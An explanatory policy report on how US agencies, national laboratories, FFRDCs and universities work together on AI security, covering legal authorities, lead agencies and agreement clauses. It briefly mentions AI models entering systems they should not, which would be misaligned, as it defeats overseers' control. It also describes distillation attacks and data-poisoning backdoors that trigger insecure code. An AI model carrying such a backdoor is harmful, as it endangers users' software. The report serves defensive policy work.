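# How the US government works with national laboratories and federally funded universities on AI security

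## The institutions involved and what they help to protect

The United States government relies on many research institutions outside the civil service, including national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, research centres that work for one department under long contracts, and universities. In recent years it has enlisted them to help protect advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of what they help to protect is private property, because a few companies, here called developers, train the most capable models. These developers include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The institutions test the models for dangerous abilities, study how an attacker might steal or corrupt them, and help the government tell developers what it knows about attackers.

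The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "AI security" as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from design through deployment. It also ordered agencies to form security partnerships with willing companies. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and code-making service, has a looser description on the web page of its *Super Intelligence Security Center*: keeping systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". "Super intelligence" has been the official term for AI since September 2026.

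### What needs protecting

The obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a thief can also remove the developer's safeguards and has no reputation, customers or regulator to worry about. The report identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, since a victim may not notice a theft or may prefer not to announce it.

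Training methods matter for a similar reason. A rival who learns how a developer prepares its data or which algorithms it uses can save a great deal of money and time. Someone who remembers these methods can also pass them on without taking any files.

Developers also have unreleased models, which their staff use before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes these models as valuable targets for theft and sabotage, but adds that stealing one is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public model, and may be harder.

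Companies already have a strong motive to prevent outages in the data centres where models train and run, because outages cost them revenue. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, therefore regard availability as well covered. They see confidentiality as partly covered, thanks to work such as RAND's graded security levels for model weights, and integrity as neglected. Their view of availability seems right for ordinary faults, but less obviously right for an attack by a foreign state, which few companies would pay to withstand on commercial grounds alone.

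Finally, the public needs protection from misuse of the models. Someone can misuse a model without breaking into any system, just by asking it for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The defence depends on knowing beforehand what help the model could provide.

### How attackers work

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. It is a legitimate and common technique, as Paganini notes in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (2026), but it becomes an attack when an outsider does it at scale against the owner's terms. The attacker opens accounts, sends a very large number of questions, and trains a rival model on the replies. This does not require access to the weights, so securing the weights does not prevent it, and the developer has to identify the attacker among its customers.

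In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security) accused six Chinese companies of doing this: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, since 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling the campaigns the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". If so, the companies depend on access that someone else can cut off. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a similar point from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who suggested in April that the abilities of distilled models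 may not hold up as detection improves.

An insider can steal without the elaborate intrusion an outsider must plan, because he already has a password and knows where things are. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) makes this point and cites cases including former Tesla engineers accused in 2019 of taking the company's Autopilot code to a Chinese competitor. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer over AI trade secrets that prosecutors alleged he had shared with two Chinese companies. Both cases involve code and know-how, and neither is a known theft of a leading model's weights.

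Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two forms of sabotage. An attacker can make a model worse at its work, which ordinary performance tests should catch. An attacker can also plant a hidden behaviour, usually by slipping poisoned text into the training data. One example is a backdoor that makes a coding model write insecure software when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only about 250 malicious documents to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). The number of documents needed barely grew with model size. The leading models are far larger, so the experiment suggests they are at risk but doesn't establish it. Banerjee and Aarne think a state is unlikely to invest in degrading American models yet, partly because they see no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level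 AI, though that could change quickly.

### The kinds of institution

The government owns all 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Federal employees run one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Contractors run the other 16, as Anderson explains in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*. The contractor-run model dates to the Manhattan Project. According to the Department of Energy, the government wanted to control the production of fissionable material while drawing on academic scientists and industrial engineers.

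The contractors include universities and companies. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) lists the University of California as the contractor for Lawrence Berkeley, Stanford for the SLAC accelerator laboratory and a Honeywell subsidiary for Sandia. Different offices of the department oversee different laboratories, according to AIP's *DOE National Laboratories*. The most important of these offices for AI security is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

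The 16 contractor-run laboratories are also federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which are research organisations that a university, non-profit or company runs under a long-term agreement with a federal sponsor. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 of them under 12 agencies, with more than $31 billion of federally supported research in fiscal 2024. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics still publishes criteria under which a centre should get at least 70 per cent of its money from the federal government, which should also own or fund most of its facilities.

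Under the government's contracting rules, in Part 35 of the *FAR Overhaul*, an FFRDC gets more access than an ordinary contractor to government staff and facilities, and to sensitive data, including data that belongs to other companies. In return, it must act independently, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to its sponsor and not use its access to compete with private firms. Agreements last up to five years, but the sponsor can renew them after a review. According to Gallo, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964.

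RAND and MITRE are non-profits that each run several FFRDCs but are not FFRDCs themselves. The rule against competing applies to the centres but not to their parent organisations, so anyone commissioning work from RAND or MITRE should ask which part of the organisation will do it.

Most of the agencies concerned with AI security already sponsor at least one research centre. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsors a cybersecurity centre run by MITRE. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors an analysis centre run by RAND and an engineering centre run by MITRE. The Pentagon's research office sponsors MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. However, Congress caps the staff time that the Defense Department may buy from its ten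 centres, and sponsors regularly ask for far more than the cap allows. The cap is 6,053 staff-years, according to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*.

The Defense Department has 15 university-affiliated research centres, which are similar to FFRDCs but belong to universities. Teaching is part of their mission, and they have more freedom than FFRDCs to compete for outside contracts. According to the department's own page, the sponsor has approval over all of a centre's work, but Gallo, citing government auditors, describes lighter supervision than FFRDCs receive.

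These centres also differ greatly in size. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for research and experimental development* shows that they received $2.18 billion in federal research money in fiscal 2024, of which $1.29 billion went to Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) received $58 million. Its director describes it in ARLIS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) as the only such centre devoted exclusively to intelligence and security.

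Most university research is done without such a standing relationship. A professor wins a grant, the university employs the team, and the researchers largely decide how to do the work. Under the contracting rules, agencies use contracts only for things the government buys for its own direct use, and grants or cooperative agreements to support research for some other public purpose.

| Kind | Who owns it | Who pays | Who directs the work | Can it hold secrets? |
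|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | The government; a contractor usually runs it | Mainly the Department of Energy | The department sets the missions, the contractor manages | Yes at the weapons laboratories; it varies elsewhere |
| Other FFRDC | A university, non-profit or company operates it, mostly in facilities the government owns or funds | At least 70% federal, usually one agency | The sponsor, within an agreed mission | Usually, where the sponsor's work needs it |
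| University-affiliated research centre | A university | Mainly the Defense Department | The military sponsor and the centre | Usually, in separate secure space |
| University on a grant | The university | The agency that gives the grant, among others | The researchers | Rarely; most of the work is open |

### Classified, controlled and public information

Classified information is information that the government judges would damage national security if it got out. Its three levels are confidential, secret and top secret. People need a security clearance and a need to know to read it, and they work with it in approved rooms on approved networks. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, treats nuclear weapons design as classified from the start, even when a private person works it out.

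Controlled unclassified information, which includes some export-controlled technical data, is the tier below classified information. People don't need a clearance to read it, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for safeguards, and contractors who store it must meet federal computer security rules. Public information has no such restrictions.

A developer's model weights normally fall outside these tiers because they are a company's trade secret, not government information. But if laboratory scientists find that a commercial model can answer a weapons question correctly, that finding may be classified, and the engineers who have to fix the model may lack the clearance to read it.

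### Why each side needs the other

The laboratories hold information that developers cannot legally access. The leader of a joint project at the three weapons laboratories says that commercial language models often fall short on questions about the laboratories' mission, because the relevant data has never left the laboratories. Even the laboratories cannot easily share it with one another. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how they train a shared model without doing so. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data, software averages the three sets of weights, and every site starts the next round from the average. Each laboratory's data stays on site, though the laboratories still needed a formal agreement before they could exchange weights. A developer cannot judge alone whether its model gives away weapons secrets,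 because it has no access to the correct answers.

FFRDCs are also useful because they have cleared staff and secure computers. Contractors run them, so many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply, which helps them recruit specialists. Their independence is another advantage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that defence FFRDCs check the government's own methods for assessing models, on the grounds that they already have the facilities and take no funding from the developers concerned.

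*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, and concludes that threats from states exceed what any one AI developer can handle. It recommends that the government share classified intelligence with developers, help vet their staff and invest in protections that make no commercial sense for a single firm. Some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to developers and governments, and they disclose that the recommendations could bring it business. The basic claim about state threats does not depend on their judgment, however, because no company has an intelligence service.

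The developers, however, have the models and most of the people who understand them. The government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, works through agreements with the companies. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to earlier arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers had supplied versions with weaker safeguards for these tests. A national laboratory can contribute the country's best weapons scientists, but it still needs access to the model to run a test.

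The laboratories are also customers of AI companies. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would get its models and that it would install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. The case for the laboratories' independence still holds, because using a company's product is different from owning its shares. But that case is weaker than "no commercial stake" suggests when a laboratory assesses a model and also relies on its maker for daily work.

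Close collaboration also gives attackers new ways in. The weapons systems are on closed networks with no outside connection, but much of the joint AI work happens on the more open research computers around them. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a hacker seeking commercial AI secrets could also obtain intelligence about nuclear work. Officials might then mistake ordinary industrial espionage for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal and respond accordingly.

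## Finding the legal authority and the lead agency

An agency needs a legal basis for the programme and an official with the power to run it before it can bring a laboratory or university into this work. As of December 2026, the legal basis is mostly presidential directives, which a later president can withdraw, plus one short provision that Congress enacted in December 2025. None of these requires a developer to take part.

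### What NSPM-11 allows

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave four officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation attacks. The four are the Defense Secretary (whom the administration calls the Secretary of War), the Energy Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, who is to work through the agency's AI security centre. The White House listed six kinds of help that the partnerships "may include", so the officials must develop partnerships but can choose what help each one includes.

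The first item on the list is threat intelligence. Section 4(c) doesn't change the classification rules, so a company still needs either cleared staff or a version of the intelligence that doesn't reveal how the government got it. The second item is joint red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system as an adversary would so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. The memorandum doesn't specify whether they should attack the model, the company's network or both, so the partners would have to settle that in writing.

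The government may also help with personnel vetting. A company can check a job applicant's references and criminal record, but only the government can check a name against intelligence files. Section 4(c) does not specify how much an agency may then tell the employer. The memorandum applies only within existing law, including the Privacy Act's limits on disclosing personal records.

Joint research is the most natural way for laboratories and universities to take part. It covers security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone", so an agency should be able to explain why a rich company needs public help with a given project. Work on withstanding a foreign intelligence service would probably qualify, but a better filter for ordinary spam accounts probably wouldn't.

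The data-centre item covers the physical and cyber security of the nation's data centres in general. This breadth matters because developers rent much of their computing power from other companies, which may have to be partners too. Finally, agencies may offer technical support like the help defence contractors get. This may be the easiest item to start with because the service already exists. The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI security centre, gives defence contractors free help such as blocking connections to known malicious web addresses.

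Section 4(c) doesn't mention universities or FFRDCs, and it involves the national laboratories through the Energy Secretary. Elsewhere, the memorandum mentions academia mainly as a source of technical talent. A university can still do the work as a contractor or grantee of one of the four officials' agencies, but the agency would have to rely on its ordinary power to fund research and pay from its existing budget, since the memorandum provides no money.

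The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026 with no known public announcement of a partnership under section 4(c). This is weak evidence that no partnership was formed, because the memorandum doesn't require an announcement and intelligence agencies have reasons not to name their partners. In August, the NSA's deputy director discussed the government's voluntary model-testing programme without saying which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Anyone planning a new programme should ask the NSA centre whether an agreement with the same developer already exists.

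### How the policy developed

NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's October 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI*, usually called NSM-25. NSM-25 had made the AI Safety Institute at NIST, since renamed CAISI, the government's main point of contact for AI companies. According to RAND, the institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The institute, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security also had 210 days to plan classified tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. NSPM-11 also rescinded the guidance associated with NSM-25, and it did not name a new main contact.

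The Trump administration's AI Action Plan came in between, in July 2025. It recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of advanced models for national security risks, and that Homeland Security set up a centre for sharing information about AI threats. It also recommended that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. These recommendations gave no agency new powers. The last one looks like an early version of section 4(c), but by June 2026 Homeland Security and CAISI were no longer leads and the Energy Department had become one.

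Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It deals mainly with the danger that AI will make cyberattacks easier:

- The Treasury must form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.
- CISA must issue directives that strengthen the defences of civilian federal agencies, and help local governments and operators of critical infrastructure get defensive tools.
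- The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The NSA's director decides which models qualify.
- The Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Officials only have to consult NIST about the framework. The order's section on frontier models also cannot be read as authority for a compulsory licence or government approval before release. The order's most useful provision for universities is a minor one that gave the White House budget office 30 days to determine whether existing grant programmes could fund applicants developing AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities.

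The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps in the order. The order relies on money agencies already have, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027. The order also leaves unclear which organisations should do some of the technical work, such as developing the benchmarks. The laboratories and FFRDCs are obvious candidates, but someone would have to ask them and pay them.

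*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by two former officials, who differ on how much policy changed with NSPM-11 in June. Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, stresses that the Biden approach sent model testing through NIST, a civilian standards body, while the new one brings it inside the national security agencies. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy for those agencies. The two views are compatible, since the government can keep similar aims while changing who pursues them. For a developer, though, dealing with an intelligence agency is quite different from dealing with NIST.

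### What Congress has enacted

Several bills would have given research institutions a firmer role in AI security. In June 2025 members of the House introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would require the NSA centre to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the most dangerous AI systems from theft. The NSA would have to collaborate with an FFRDC that had already studied how to secure AI models from states and other well-resourced attackers. One of RAND's FFRDCs would qualify if it did RAND's research on securing model weights.

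The House bill would also have the playbook identify any level of security that requires substantial government involvement in building or overseeing advanced AI, and describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment. The bill does not authorise such a project.

The U.S. Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* would require the NSA to work with relevant national laboratories, university-affiliated research centers, and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), and to consult the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as appropriate. It would also require two reports to Congress within a year.

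Congress passed neither bill in that form. Instead it put a weaker version into the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 6601 requires the NSA's director to develop and publish guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states. The guidance must also cover sabotage and weak points in the supply chain. But working with research institutions, which had been a duty, became optional. The director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with other agencies, research entities and companies. The section sets no deadline for the guidance.

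| Text | NSA's duty | Role of research institutions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, June 2025 | Write an AI Security Playbook | NSA must work with an FFRDC that has relevant research | Not enacted |
| Senate bill, 2025 | Write security guidance | NSA must work with national laboratories, university-affiliated centres and FFRDCs | Not enacted |
| Section 6601, December 2025 | Publish security guidance | NSA may work with research entities | Law |

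Section 6601 is still the best legal basis for a university programme. Its term "research entities" is broad enough to include an ordinary university department, and the director may supply computing resources as part of the collaboration. Unlike a presidential memorandum, it stays in force until Congress changes it. However, it covers only collaboration on developing the guidance, so an agency that used it for something like a permanent monitoring service for developers would be stretching the text.

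The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a newer bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported to the full Senate in May 2026, would go beyond guidance. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot in which the NSA centre shares threat information with AI companies that serve the military or intelligence agencies. Section 704 would have the centre offer academic and private researchers a subsidised test-bed, where they could study unreleased models if the developers agreed. The NSA could restrict what researchers publish only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. The test-bed would be valuable to universities, most of which have no other way to see such models. Oddly, the bill tells the NSA to use resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which Trump rescinded in January 2025.

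This bill does not appear to have become law. Congress often passes intelligence bills as part of the annual defence act, as it did in 2025. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the future of the fiscal 2027 defence act as uncertain in mid-November, and Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth presses lawmakers on fiscal 2027 budget* reported continuing disputes over it on 5 December. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

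### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order renaming AI "super intelligence", along with an accord with leading AI companies. According to MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, the order applies to official communications, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. For now the new term has the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence", though the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one. The order therefore doesn't appear to change any agency's powers over AI. NSPM-11 and the pending Senate bill still use the old name of the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, so it is safest to give both names in an agreement.

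The accord is a voluntary framework under which companies monitor and audit their own advanced systems. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court will enforce it. On 3 December administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss how to carry it out. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These milestones mostly concern whether models behave safely, for example by staying out of systems they should not enter, and none specifically addresses theft. They also offer FFRDCs no obvious role, because private firms sell auditing services and FFRDCs may not compete with them.

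Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, a task force that coordinates federal dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and various public groups. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which names three other leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members.

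The task force has 120 days to report to the president, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* cites a Wall Street Journal account of the charter, under which the group will review how the government learns of breaches and recommend stronger responses under existing authorities. Under the charter, the group will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times. A general duty to report these incidents would probably need new legislation, so the task force's report could matter a good deal for threat sharing even though the task force cannot impose anything itself.

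*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no visible role in the project. The task force is supposed to coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security, so CISA may have some influence through its parent department. Its absence is still strange, because its main business is helping critical infrastructure operators defend themselves, and Executive Order 14409 had given it more of that work only four months earlier. None of the task force's four named leaders is from the Energy or Commerce departments either, which leaves the national laboratories and CAISI without an obvious advocate among them.

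Some Democrats doubt the task force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. She is right about durability, at least, because the president set up the task force without a statute and can close it without one. An agency can use the task force to settle a dispute or get a decision, but shouldn't cite it as the legal basis for a contract.

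### Choosing among the possible leads

Five agencies could plausibly lead a programme. They differ in their legal authority, their expertise and how far developers are likely to trust them. Developers seldom say publicly which agencies they trust, so the last column below is a judgement based on past agreements and disputes.

| Agency | Main powers | Expertise | Developers' likely trust |
|---|---|---|---|
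| NSA | Writes guidance under section 6601, designates covered frontier models, shares the lead under section 4(c) | Foreign attackers and their methods | Mixed |
| CAISI | Tests models by agreement; cannot compel anyone | Evaluating AI models | Probably the highest |
| Energy | Oversees the national laboratories, controls nuclear weapons information, shares the lead under section 4(c) | Weapons science and supercomputing | Fairly good |
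| CISA | Issues binding directives, but only to civilian federal agencies | Defending civilian networks and infrastructure | Uncertain |
| Treasury | Runs the clearinghouse for software flaws | Financial risk, with little record in AI | Untested |

The NSA has the strongest claim to lead if the aim is to protect model weights from foreign spies. It has a statutory duty to write the relevant guidance, and it collects the intelligence that would inform that guidance. Its centre also invites national laboratories and academia to become partners. However, the NSA describes the centre's mission as promoting secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. A developer that sells nothing to the military fits that description poorly, so a programme for such a company should rely on section 4(c) or section 6601.

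The NSA's main handicap is that developers may not trust it. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta reports. The agency breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so a developer could reasonably wonder whether it would help fix a weakness or keep it for its own use. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. Developers face further pressure from NSPM-11, which directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly depart from its policies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. Anthropic nevertheless attended the December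 meeting on the accord, so these disputes have not ended cooperation.

The NSA began a reorganisation in October 2026 that includes a new mission centre for AI, with full operation planned for January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). If a partner signs an agreement now, the people responsible for it may move during the reorganisation.

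CAISI already has testing agreements with developers, but the June directives gave it no leading role. Because of those agreements, it could lead a testing programme, with a national laboratory supplying the weapons knowledge. It would be a poor choice to lead a programme that depends on secret intelligence about attackers, because it would have to get nearly all of that intelligence from others.

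The Energy Department makes the most sense as the lead agency where the work needs its laboratories or involves nuclear secrets. CISA could pass warnings to a much wider group of companies than the NSA usually deals with, though CISA's directives do not bind developers. The Treasury's role seems too narrow for it to lead anything beyond handling software flaws.

### Whether several leads cause confusion

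A common complaint is that too many agencies are in charge, and the directives support it. Section 4(c) has four leads, which have to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". Executive Order 14409 gives both the benchmarking and the voluntary framework to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly. Yet the Congressional Research Service's summary, which lists the lead agency first, puts the NSA first for benchmarking and the Treasury first for the framework under which companies disclose their models. The order's text contains no such division of labour, but a developer's lawyers may well read it the same way.

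Defenders of the arrangement can reply that each agency holds powers the others lack. The NSA can't run the weapons laboratories, the Energy Department can't order a civilian agency to repair its network, and CISA doesn't collect foreign intelligence. Many of these powers come from statutes, so a president could not merge them by memorandum, and a single lead agency would still have to ask the others for help.

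This reply is right about powers but doesn't justify having every agency approach the developers separately. A company with a small security team could face overlapping requests for model access, briefings and staff lists, each with its own confidentiality terms. It might also tell one agency about an intrusion and wrongly assume that the others know. The number of offices also keeps growing. The CIA recently created a single point of contact for companies. This helps companies that deal with the CIA, but it adds another contact for a developer that already talks to the NSA, CAISI and the Department of Energy.

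NSM-25 sensibly gave companies one main point of contact while letting other agencies keep their powers. The four officials could restore that arrangement without new legislation by naming one contact for each developer under their section 4(c) duty to coordinate. The agreement with the developer could then state which agency supplies each service and under what authority. The Super Intelligence Force could do the same across the whole government, including CAISI, CISA and the Treasury, which section 4(c) leaves out.

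## Choosing an institution and writing the agreement

Once an agency has the legal authority, it has to choose an institution and a form of agreement. The choice of institution depends mostly on what information the work needs. Only a weapons laboratory is likely to have both the knowledge and the permission to test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon. An FFRDC suits long-running confidential advice, for example on protecting model weights, because it can keep the same cleared team together for years. A university is better when outsiders should be able to check the results, as with research on detecting poisoned training data. If university researchers need access to secrets, the agency should look first at a university-affiliated research centre, which usually already has secure space.

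### The main instruments

A company and a federal laboratory that want to do research together normally sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The U.S. Code lets the laboratory accept money, staff and property from the company and provide staff and property in return, but the laboratory can't pay the company. Each side normally owns what its own staff invent. The laboratory must offer the company the option of an exclusive licence to inventions by laboratory staff, in a field of use the two sides have agreed in advance. The government keeps a free licence for its own purposes.

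By law, the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets that a company brings to the joint work. It can withhold the results of that work for up to five years if they would have counted as trade secrets had they come from the company. The summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a* gives a limit of 30 years for special cases such as certain nuclear information. Five years is long enough for most findings about a particular model, which will be obsolete by then, but it may be too short for a study of weak points in a data centre that will run for decades.

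A contractor-run laboratory must send its agency the draft CRADA and a joint work statement, and get approval before signing. According to PolicyRisk, the agency head has 30 days to review an agreement. CRADAs work well for research that both sides want but are less suitable for a critical assessment, because the company helps write the work statement and could narrow it to exclude awkward questions.

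A laboratory can also do paid work for a company or another agency, which the Department of Energy calls a strategic partnership project. The customer covers the full cost, usually in advance, and a company can often own the resulting inventions. The department has to agree that the work fits the laboratory's mission and does not put the laboratory in direct competition with American firms. This arrangement suits a well-defined task that needs rare equipment, such as examining a suspicious chip. If a developer hires a laboratory to judge whether its model is safe to release, the arrangement is a poor fit because the developer is paying for its own assessment.

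Other-transaction agreements fall outside the ordinary rules for procurement contracts and grants, and an agency needs specific authority from Congress to use them. The agency and its partner can negotiate intellectual property and payment terms that a standard contract would not allow, which helps attract companies that avoid government work. But many standard protections apply only if they are written into the agreement.

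An agency that sponsors an FFRDC can give it a task quickly, without holding a competition. The process is slower for other agencies because they have to go through the sponsor, which must confirm that the work is within the centre's mission. They usually transfer the money to the sponsor as well. At the defence centres, the cap on staff time may leave no staff time for other agencies' work.

Grants suit open research that any developer could use. They work poorly when an agency needs a specific answer by a set date, because the researchers largely run the project. Cooperative agreements are similar, except that agency staff are substantially involved in the work. Neither gives researchers access to an unreleased model, because only the model's developer can grant it.

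A memorandum of understanding records that two parties intend to work together. It usually commits neither of them to spend money or hand anything over. That makes it easy to sign and useful for starting discussions, but a developer should not send anything valuable to a laboratory based on a memorandum alone.

### What FFRDC sponsoring agreements allow

Every FFRDC has a sponsoring agreement, which must specify whether the centre can take work from anyone besides its sponsor. If it can, the agreement also sets out the procedure and any limits on who the other customers may be. For example, a centre may be allowed to work for any federal agency but not for companies. An agency that wants a centre to test a developer's model should read this clause first.

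The ban on competing with companies prevents a centre from bidding when a federal agency asks for proposals, unless the contract is to run an FFRDC. It doesn't prevent a centre from answering an agency's request for information or doing work that its sponsor assigns directly. However, a sponsor that assigned routine security testing to its centre would in effect be taking business from private firms, and they would have reason to complain.

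These limits help a centre to be independent of developers, because it has no products to sell them and can't bid against them. But they make it more dependent on its sponsor, which decides whether to renew the agreement. A centre that the NSA sponsors could assess a developer's defences frankly, but it would find it much more awkward to assess whether the NSA was sharing enough intelligence with that developer.

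The contractor-run national laboratories are FFRDCs too, but the Department of Energy encourages them to work with industry and has standard agreements for doing so. The FFRDC rules therefore restrict their dealings with developers less than those of a centre that works only for the government.

### The clauses a security agreement needs

The most useful public templates are the draft contracts that the Department of Energy posted in July 2026 for the Genesis Mission, its programme for applying AI to science. *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) includes a funding agreement between the department and the winning team, and a short "bridge agreement" between the team and a national laboratory. The bridge agreement relies on the CRADA law, but the team and the laboratory do not pay each other, because the department pays the laboratory directly. A separate data use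 agreement covers datasets, model weights, prompts and test results.

The bridge agreement has two versions, and choosing the wrong one could seriously harm a developer. One protects confidential results and works together with the data use agreement. The other, for open projects, bars the parties from exchanging proprietary information and commits them to release what they generate, including model weights, under an open-source licence.

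The Genesis drafts deal with most of the questions that a security agreement has to answer, but they are for unclassified science and need additions:

| Question | Genesis drafts | What to add for security work |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see the model? | People who need access, with logs of what they do | A list of names that the developer has approved |
| Where does it run? | On laboratory computers or cloud services that both sides have approved | Whether a copy of the weights may leave the developer's own systems |
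| Who owns the results? | Each side owns what it develops alone; they share what they develop jointly | Who controls a newly found attack or weakness |
| Who can publish? | Either side, after giving the other 30 days to object | A rule for findings that would help attackers |
| Who needs a clearance? | Nobody, because the work is unclassified | Which agency sponsors the clearances, and for how many people |
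| When must they report a breach? | "Promptly" | A deadline in hours |
| How can they leave? | With 30 days' written notice | Deletion of every copy, with proof |

Decisions about access and location depend on each other. A developer can let testers send questions to a model on its own servers, which keeps the weights there but lets the developer see every question. This is impossible if the questions are classified. The developer can instead install the model on a government computer, but it then has to trust someone else's security. An agreement could also combine the two, with most testing on the developer's servers and only the classified part inside the laboratory.

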